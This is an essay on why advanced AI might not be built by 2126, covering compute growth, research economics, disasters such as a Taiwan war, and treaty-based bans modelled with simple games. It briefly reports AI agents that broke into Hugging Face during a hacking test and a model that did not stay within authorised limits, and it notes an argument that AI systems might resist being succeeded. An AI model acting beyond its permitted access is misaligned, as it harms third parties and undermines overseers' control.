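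Cunningham and colleagues estimate that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. On that estimate, ninety years of 10 per cent annual growth in effective compute would add about 56 points. That is three and a half times the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The relationship might break down, and the index could rise without models getting better at choosing research questions. But if more compute did not help with whatever was still missing, the obstacle would be a technical plateau rather than a lack of resources.

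A rate of 10 per cent a year is modest. If AI's share of the world economy stayed constant and the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, better chips and algorithms would together need to add only 7 per cent. So the effort could stall until 2126 only if growth fell close to zero or the remaining gap were very large.

### What could bring growth near zero

An investment bust is the most obvious near-term danger. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, fund most of the companies' spending. If investors stopped expecting large profits, they could withdraw much of that money within months. The field has recovered from two such "AI winters", one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s.

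A bust would have to last extraordinarily long to delay advanced AI until 2126. If it cut effective compute by 90 per cent and growth then resumed at 10 per cent a year, the field would recover in about 24 years, with more than half the century left. This estimate is pessimistic, because published algorithms would remain available after companies went bankrupt, and buyers could still use the companies' buildings and power connections. A bust would do more lasting damage if it closed chip factories and scattered the people who know how to run them. Even then, investors and governments in every large country would have to stay away for decades, or return several times and fail each time.

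Growth could also fade because the research keeps getting harder. Economists often describe this with a *research production function*. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones,

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

The left side is the rate at which researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, but λ is smaller if they duplicate one another's work. The last term is the effect of past discoveries, which can provide new tools but also use up the easy ideas.

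The meaning of β is clearer if we divide both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ / *A*^β.

With β = 0, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. With β above zero, ideas get harder to find, and growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. With β below zero, progress makes further progress so much easier that growth speeds up even if the number of researchers stays constant.

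Evidence from other industries suggests that β is well above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

AI research appears to depend on growing inputs in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including both people and computing power for experiments, have each roughly tripled every year. This implies that λ and β are about equal. If both are 1 and research effort stops growing, efficiency will rise by the same absolute amount each year. After 90 years it will be about 100 times higher, but growing by only about 1 per cent a year. If both are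 0.5, it will be about 2,500 times higher. Constant effort could therefore still achieve a good deal in a century, but nearly all of the current speed of progress comes from adding more people and chips.

The number of researchers might also fall. Jones has argued in *The End of Economic Growth?* that a shrinking population could eventually bring growth in living standards to an end, since fewer people have fewer ideas. The same equation shows why. With λ and β equal to 1, an initial growth rate *g* and a research workforce that shrinks at a constant rate *n*, the highest level that *A* can ever reach is

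1 + *g*/*n*

times its starting value. With *g* at 110 per cent, which corresponds to a tripling every year, and *n* at 1 per cent, progress would stop for good at 111 times the starting level.

The economist Robin Hanson has forecast an "innovation pause" for a similar reason. He expects innovation to nearly stop once the world's population and economy begin to shrink. He expects it to resume only after small groups with many children, such as the Amish, have grown large enough to replace the present culture. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares a world with a shrinking population to one where the only new technology comes from Switzerland.

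Population decline would probably come too late to explain a failure by 2126. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak in the mid-2080s. Even if the number of AI researchers began falling by 1 per cent a year in 2036, the example above would still give a 66-fold improvement by 2126, compared with 100-fold if the workforce stayed constant. The decline matters much more over several centuries.

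The world also leaves a great deal of talent unused. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that neither Jones nor MacAskill really considers the benefits of educating much of the world's population to Swiss levels. That would be a one-off gain, but it could offset many decades of decline. Schliesser also quotes a caveat from Jones's paper that AI might improve our ability to produce ideas enough to keep growth going while the population shrinks.

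### Whether AI could do the research itself

If AI systems can replace human researchers, better AI will produce better algorithms, which will produce better AI. Jones's equation then needs another term, because research effort grows with the capability of the AI that researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can accelerate without any growth in people or chips if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

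The return to research is the ratio λ/β, which they put at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch index, which rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute increases by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The loop can therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current figure at about 9 per cent. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Early in 2025, when Claude models scored about 16 points lower, nobody had shown convincingly that AI helped with engineering at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower. But they think the figure is rising, and do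 not rule out that the loop will soon become strong enough.

This threshold is the right one for predicting an explosion in AI progress, but avoiding a stall requires less. In the earlier example, research effort stopped growing and algorithms improved 100-fold in 90 years. If AI adds to research effort at the estimated 9 per cent per point, the improvement becomes about 8,000-fold. Even if the human workforce also shrinks by 1 per cent a year, it is about 3,000-fold. These figures are illustrative and do not account for the finding that better algorithms need more computing power to be useful. But they show that a loop too weak to cause an explosion could largely make up for a lack of new researchers.

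Other evidence from 2026 suggests the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in one of Anthropic's comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier.

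It is less clear that better coding will lead to much better algorithms. AI might speed up the parts of research that are easy to check and leave the rest as slow as before. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If the two processes start out equally expensive and AI makes the second almost free, the total cost only halves. Progress then depends entirely on the first process, which AI has not improved.

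Experiments are another likely bottleneck. OpenAI spent only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A million AI researchers would be much less useful if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. The loop is therefore least reliable during a long shortage of computing power, when it would help most. It could help more with a shortage of people, since a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow.

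### Why slow impact is not the same as failure

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world slowly "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because companies must first turn models into useful products, people must learn to use them, and institutions must reorganise around them. American air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology is well known. Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they are not predicting a stall in AI progress, though readers sometimes take them to be.

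Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI doing its own research will lead to superintelligence, since better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described their framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He did not claim that capabilities would stop improving before then.

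The essay in The Gradient makes a related argument about economic growth. Suppose an economy only writes essays and constructs buildings, with half its workers in each trade, and people always want the two in the same proportion. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster, output only about doubles, because construction still takes as long as before. The same applies to science when a researcher has to both read papers and handle test tubes. The essay therefore defines "transformative" AI by its effect on productivity, and argues that AI must improve every essential step before growth can take off.

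By that definition, a world could have advanced AI without transformative AI. Suppose that in 2080 an AI system can do the work of nearly any doctor, lawyer or scientist, but hospitals and courts refuse to use it and laboratories lack the robots to carry out its experiments. Economic growth might look ordinary. Civilisation would still have built advanced AI, and a government or a criminal group might use it long before hospitals did.

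Slow adoption could still contribute to a stall. If customers take decades to find profitable uses for AI, revenue may not grow fast enough to repay the investors who paid for the data centres. Companies would then have less money for the next generation of models. But revenue would still be growing, and even 10 per cent a year would be slow growth for an industry that has been tripling its revenue.

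## Failure because a disaster interrupts the work

AI could advance a long way in a century of slow growth, but only if chip factories, power stations and universities keep working. A great-power war, a severe pandemic or a deep depression could close many of them for years. But a disaster would have to be far worse than anything industrial civilisation has been through to delay advanced AI until 2126.

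### How a disaster would stop AI research

War is the most direct threat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that it could destroy data centres, chip factories and power stations, cut the trade that supplies them, and send engineers to the front. Governments might take the remaining chips for military use, and the threat of war alone might make investors pull out. Many leading researchers live around San Francisco or in London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think losing thousands of them could set the field back years.

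A pandemic can kill specialists, close borders and keep workers at home, though it leaves buildings intact. Covid-19 disrupted chip supplies but did not stop AI research, and OpenAI published GPT-3 during the first lockdowns. A far deadlier disease could do more damage, for instance by leaving too few people to run power grids.

A depression mainly reduces funding. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, American patent applications fell by more than 40 per cent in the Great Depression and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. But invention continued, and Turing published his model of a computer during the Depression.

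War can also speed up research. During the Second World War, the British and American governments paid for some of the first electronic computers, to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. An online post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, warns that if American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, they might start secret state programmes with little room for safety research. It also says the two countries might sabotage each other so badly that AI came much later. Governments at war might want military AI more but have fewer chips to build it.

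### Dependence on Taiwan

The supply of chips is especially vulnerable because so much of it comes from Taiwan. TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* (Cambou, 2026) notes that such figures depend on what counts as "advanced". On a broader definition, Taiwan had 68 per cent of world capacity for advanced chips, and the research firm TrendForce expected this to fall to 60 per cent in 2027, according to *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven). TSMC also has capable rivals. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation to market in early 2026, months before TSMC's were due, according to the *McClean Report May 2026* (TechInsights).

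Those rivals could not replace TSMC quickly. *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, an opinion article in The Straits Times, argues that no other company can make advanced chips in the quantities that Nvidia and Apple need. Even chips made in the United States must go to Taiwan for packaging, the delicate last step of manufacture. TSMC is investing $265 billion in factories in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). But Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the American projects under way would give the country only about 10 per cent of world chip output in 2030.

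Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. A blockade could have much the same effect without destroying anything.

Either could also set off a depression. A researcher at the bureau that runs Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park suggested that a single missile strike there could cut world output by 6 to 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*.

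Estimates of how long the shortage would last vary widely. A 2021 study described in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* estimated that replacing Taiwan's chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. The post on Taiwan cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

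Money would probably not be the main difficulty, since $350 billion is less than half of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Skills could take longer to replace. Haver Analytics notes that TSMC's most advanced research and much of its manufacturing know-how remain in Taiwan, despite the new factories abroad.

Even 15 years would be a small part of a century, and some work would continue elsewhere. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reported that Chinese regulators were considering whether to stop Chinese companies from using foreign factories for their advanced chips. Such a ban would slow Chinese AI at first but leave China less dependent on TSMC if a war came.

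### The chance of derailment before 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how likely war, pandemic and depression were to delay "transformative AGI" beyond 2043, as part of a wider calculation about whether anyone would build it by then. They start from the arithmetic of background risk. An event that happens once a century on average has about an 18 per cent chance of happening at least once in 20 years, which they round to 20. If there are five such events, all independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

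1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

A forecaster who ignores each kind of disaster because it is rare will therefore underestimate the chance that some disaster will happen.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 per cent, mostly because of Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past their deadline at about 75 per cent, which gives a combined chance of 30 per cent. They gave natural and engineered pandemics a 5 per cent chance each of causing such a delay. They assumed a 0.5 per cent chance of a depression each year, or about 10 per cent over 20 years, and guessed that half of all depressions would delay AGI past the deadline.

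They also made rougher guesses for 2100. The bottom row of the table comes from multiplying together their chances of avoiding each kind of derailment.

| Disaster | Chance of derailing AGI by 2043 | Chance of derailing AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 10% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 5% |
| Depression | 5% | 2% |
| Any of the three | about 40% | about 16% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the figure for war higher because they thought progress in AI might itself provoke an attack. A government that expected a rival's AGI to ruin its exports and outclass its army might strike before the rival had finished. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise suggests that China might try to slow American AI if its leaders believed a breakthrough was near. However, the Straits Times opinion article cites an American intelligence assessment that China's leaders have no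 current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

The 40 per cent total is only the chance of missing the 2043 deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI came by then, it would probably come in the last few years, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. The risk of derailment is lower for 2100 because, although more disasters can happen by then, there is also more time to recover from them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a disaster could hold up the work for decades without preventing AGI by 2100. A disaster would prevent AGI by that date only if it lastingly removed people's ability to build it or their interest in doing so.

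By that standard, 16 per cent looks high, and they give little argument for it. It may be high partly because their target is more demanding than advanced AI, since it includes cheap robots that can do most physical work.

### From years of delay to a century

Suppose that researchers would build advanced AI in 2050 if nothing interrupted them. A war that set them back 15 years would delay it until 2065. A single disaster would have to set them back more than 76 years to delay it past 2126. A series of disasters could also do this, but they would have to be frequent and severe. If disasters stopped all AI research for 15 of every 25 years, a century would still contain 40 years of work, which is more than the 24 years needed in this example.

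Industrial countries have recovered from terrible wars in much less than a century. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, yet West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about a decade. American industry was undamaged, so the United States could supply them with machinery and loans. Such help might not be available after a worse war.

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. But Europe kept its technology, and Gutenberg was printing with movable type about a hundred years after the plague arrived. A disease that killed half of humanity today would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s, when companies were already selling microprocessors. The number of survivors would probably matter less than whether they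 could keep power, transport and specialised factories running.

A disaster might cause industrial civilisation to collapse. *How long until recovery after collapse* (Jehn 2024) uses history to estimate how long recovery would take. People reduced to hunting and gathering would need about 2,000 years to re-establish farming. Early farming societies have typically taken another 2,500 years to become complex pre-industrial states, and industrialisation took roughly 500 more. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. On these figures, even a worldwide fall to pre-industrial conditions would rule out advanced AI by 2126.

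These times may be too long, because survivors could read about things that earlier societies had to discover. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in only 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Jehn thinks survivors of a global collapse would probably be slower, because no industrial country would be left to learn from. Earlier generations would also have used up much of the easily mined coal and metal.

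If civilisation collapsed in 2050, even survivors who matched China's pace would not have an industrial economy again until 2100, leaving 26 years to build advanced AI. The first time, it took about 75 years to get from the invention of the transistor in 1947 to the training of GPT-4. So a worldwide collapse of industry would probably prevent advanced AI until 2126, whereas the loss of Taiwan's factories alone would not.

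### What would survive

After a shorter interruption, researchers would be able to build on earlier work. Textbooks and scientific papers exist in many copies, and so do the *weights* of some AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI publish the weights of leading models for anyone to download. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so survivors with a few working machines might still be able to ask a model from 2026 how to repair a generator or make an antibiotic.

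Chips wear out. If 5 per cent of them failed each year and nobody could make more, half would be gone after 14 years and 99 per cent after 90. Saved AI model weights would then be useless until somebody could build computers again, and they would last that long only if people kept copying them onto new drives.

The practical skill of making advanced chips may be harder to preserve than either, because engineers pass much of it on by working together. Most of this skill might survive a ten-year interruption. After fifty years, nearly everyone who had it would be dead or retired, and their successors would have to relearn much of it by trial and error.

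### Why these are not safe worlds without AI

Most disasters would delay advanced AI, but not beyond 2126. Any that delayed it longer would have to be among the worst imaginable. Those futures lack advanced AI because a catastrophe has already happened, so they cannot count as worlds that stayed safe by doing without it. In the most extreme case, advanced AI is never built because a disease kills everyone in 2060.

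This selection effect changes the meaning of P(*C* given not *A*), the chance of existential catastrophe if nobody builds advanced AI by 2126. In an invented example, a disaster interrupts the work in 20 of 100 futures without advanced AI. Ten of those 20 end in existential catastrophe, as do 8 of the other 80. The overall risk is 18 per cent, but it is 50 per cent where a disaster interrupted the work and 10 per cent elsewhere. The 10 interrupted futures that eventually recover will still have suffered a global catastrophe. Interrupted futures could raise a real estimate of P(*C* given not *A*) in the same way.

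A government deciding whether to join a treaty against advanced AI should give more weight to the 10 per cent than to the 18 per cent. The 18 per cent includes disasters that prevented advanced AI from being developed, and signing a treaty would not cause those disasters.

The disaster could also result from the attempt to build advanced AI. If the United States and China fought a nuclear war over the race to build it, the survivors might have no advanced AI in 2126. The deaths in that war would be a harm of trying to develop advanced AI rather than of going without it.

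## Failure because societies agree not to build it

If societies agreed not to build advanced AI, they would do so through a worldwide ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe three possible bans. The mildest would allow existing systems and forbid more capable ones, although the line between the two would be unclear. A stricter ban would cover all machine learning, and the strictest would outlaw artificial computation, including programming languages. The draft treaties so far are close to the mildest ban, since the others would take away technology that billions of people already use.

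### Why a ban is hard to agree

Governments would first have to believe that the danger is serious. Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He said that governments had made industries do what they wanted in the world wars because everyone could see the emergency, whereas AI risk was "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

Experts also disagree about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Asked about the consequences of AI that outperforms humans at every task, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, but most put the chance lower.

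Even a government that accepted the danger would be tempted to keep developing AI, because AI makes money, engineers enjoy improving it, and economies come to depend on it. Cappelen and colleagues warn of points of no return, after which people rely on AI so heavily that they find further development hard to resist. This worry seems weaker for a mild ban that stops only further development, since a hospital could keep the AI that reads its scans and would give up only later versions that it had never used.

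The third obstacle is the race between developers. Whoever succeeds first gets most of the reward, but everyone bears the risk, and a developer that drops out does not stop its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let other countries continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

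In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists four ways such a race can end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Only an enforced stop or mutual destruction would leave the world without advanced AI, and mutual destruction would interrupt development without any agreement to stop it.

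### The race as a game

A simple game shows how these obstacles combine. Countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each country does, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

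These scores leave out the danger of AI itself. Suppose that any race, with one racer or two, has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that scores −6 for both countries. If A races alone, its average score is now

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2,

which is less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if B is going to race anyway, A faces the catastrophe whatever it does. It then scores −0.4 by racing and −1.2 by holding back, so it still races. Agreeing about the danger removes the temptation to race alone, but not the fear that the other side will race. Each country will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

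Inspections make trust less necessary. Return to the first table, without the danger, and suppose that a treaty gives inspectors a probability *d* of finding a secret project in time to shut it down. A country that they catch gets the score for mutual restraint, 3, minus a penalty *F*. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too when

3 > (1 − *d*) × 4 + *d* × (3 − *F*), which simplifies to *d* × (1 + *F*) > 1.

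With no penalty, a country that cheats would be no worse off than an honest one, even if inspectors caught every cheat. With a penalty of 3, inspectors need to catch more than one secret project in four to make cheating worse than honesty. The next table shows A's average score in all three versions of the game. In the last column, inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching each cheat, and the penalty is 3.

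| | No treaty, danger ignored | No treaty, 20% chance of catastrophe | Treaty, danger ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Under the treaty, A does better by holding back whatever B does. Inspections discourage A from cheating and also protect it if B cheats.

The result depends heavily on how much a country expects to gain by winning. If A thought that building superintelligence first would let it dominate the world, it might value sole victory at 20 instead of 4. With the same penalty, inspectors would have to catch more than 85 per cent of secret projects. They would also have to catch these projects early, since a country that had already built an obedient superintelligence might be too powerful to punish.

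### What could bring a ban about

Cappelen and colleagues describe three paths to a ban, including reflection, in which governments debate the question and conclude that very powerful AI is too dangerous to build. They compare this to the abolition of slavery. In a less noble version, rulers ban further progress because it threatens an order that favours them. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but concede that governments do not yet have the political will for one.

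AI systems might also persuade humanity to ban research into more capable AI. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AI systems may have reason not to improve themselves, since a more capable successor might not share their goals. But this seems unlikely to prevent advanced AI for a century. The system would have to argue well enough to win over the world's governments, yet still be unable to do most expert work. A company could also train another system that did not argue for a ban.

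The third path is a frightening accident, which could convince sceptics and help countries coordinate by making it obvious which capability to ban. However, Cappelen and colleagues point out that small accidents are likely but change few minds, while an accident that killed half of humanity would surely produce a ban but is much less likely. An accident is also more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and no small technical change would have prevented it. Deaths alone are not enough, since cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal.

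An attack in July 2026 partly tested the criteria of Cappelen and colleagues. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. AI was plainly responsible, but nobody died, and OpenAI treated the attack as a problem that better controls could fix. As the criteria would suggest, the attack led to pauses and inquiries but not to a ban.

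### How a ban would be enforced

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They want an international authority to monitor any group of more than about eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's governance team, drafted a fifteen-article treaty for a halt led by the United States and China.

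The draft relies on controlling chips because they are expensive, specialised and hard to make. Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips from their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories so that no new chips went missing.

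At the declared sites, inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They could use cameras and power meters, or require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, slow connections would still let companies run a finished model but make it impractical to train a large one. The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
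|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The upper limit is slightly below what developers had used for some of the leading models of August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

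Without limits on research, developers could find ways to do more with less computation. The draft therefore restricts work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips, but allows narrower work such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to interview and track. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. A small team working on an entirely different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

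Penalties start with sanctions and could escalate to sabotage or air strikes on data centres, which would carry their own dangers. The draft is also weak when the suspect is a superpower. Every member of the treaty's Executive Council must agree to a surprise inspection, and the only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to detect cheating and on its own threats to deter it.

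Aguirre's proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), relies more on the hardware. Countries that make advanced chips would set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and their chips would report directly to it how much computing they did. Countries that refused to join would have trouble buying advanced hardware. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposes a worldwide limit on computation, with an enforcement agency and protection for whistleblowers. Automatic reporting would need fewer inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect chips that can resist government tampering to take another two to five years to develop.

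Delay also makes a ban harder to enforce. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading a growing share of the company's AI research. If an existing model can invent better training methods, inspectors would have to check how people use old models as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Checking use is much more intrusive.

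### Why the limit has to keep falling

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose that developers need 10^24 operations to build some forbidden system today. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After ten years, developers would need only

10^24 / 3^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^19

operations. The limit would have to fall about 59,000-fold just to block the same system. Sixteen H100s, which would have needed two years to train it at the start, could now do so in about 18 minutes.

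This is why a lasting ban has to restrict research as well as computing power. But the ban probably couldn't stop every improvement, since some would come from permitted work and others from secret projects. If it slowed improvement to 10 per cent a year, the limit on computing power would still have to fall by a factor of about 14,000 (1.1^100) over a century.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Fall in the limit after 10 years | Fall after 100 years | Time until the limit reaches 10^22 |
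|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 59,000-fold | The trend could not last that long | 4 years |
| 10% | 2.6-fold | 14,000-fold | 48 years |
| 3% | 1.3-fold | 19-fold | 156 years |

The last column matters because developers could train models below 10^22 operations without telling anyone. Once the limit had fallen that far, they could build the forbidden system without inspection. The authority would have to monitor ever smaller companies and laboratories, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt it could do and think it would be wrong to try. To keep the limit above 10^22 operations for a century, the ban would have to hold improvement below about 4.7 per cent a year.

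The calculation may overstate the problem. If better algorithms mainly help large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some capabilities may require large training runs however much algorithms improve. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold in one step. A discovery like that could undermine a limit before the authority could lower it.

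Some advocates of a ban have planned for this. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved, and Aguirre's agency could lower its limit for the same reason. A ban could therefore last a long time, but it would have to become stricter even if the danger stayed the same. People who accepted inspections of a few hundred data centres might not accept inspections of every university.

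### Whether useful technologies always get built

Many people doubt that any ban on such a useful technology could last. Bostrom made this idea precise in his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*. His *technological completion conjecture* is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide.

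There is a good argument that a ban on advanced AI would not last a century. It would fail if anyone, anywhere, built the technology even once. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a ban could have no more than a 0.7 per cent chance of failing each year. Even if nobody worked on AI, progress in other fields would make it easier to build. Better chips for video games or a better understanding of the brain might help, for example.

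But the conjecture sets no deadline, so advanced AI could be inevitable in the long run and still not exist in 2126. The conjecture might also be false. Bostrom himself notes that people might never develop some possible technology even if research in general continues. The historical record can't settle this, because it is biased towards technologies that somebody built.

A technology must also seem useful to the people who would build it. A government that expected advanced AI to escape its control would have less reason to want it, as the second version of the game showed. Advanced AI is also unusually easy to obstruct while it depends on thousands of chips from a handful of factories, though it would become harder to obstruct if the computation needed kept falling. The case that advanced AI is not inevitable is therefore fairly strong for the next ten or twenty years, but weaker for a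 whole century.

### What happened in 2026

Until 2026, most of the evidence suggested that AI companies would not slow down voluntarily. That changed after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident that it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

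In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to stop before building advanced AI, and OpenAI still aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

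The American government showed even less interest in stopping. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, and that he had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "superintelligence", his administration's name for AI in general.

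Diplomacy with China went further than these remarks might suggest. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The meeting produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

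Before the two presidents met again in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to share methods of testing advanced models before release (UA.News, *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*). On 19 November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

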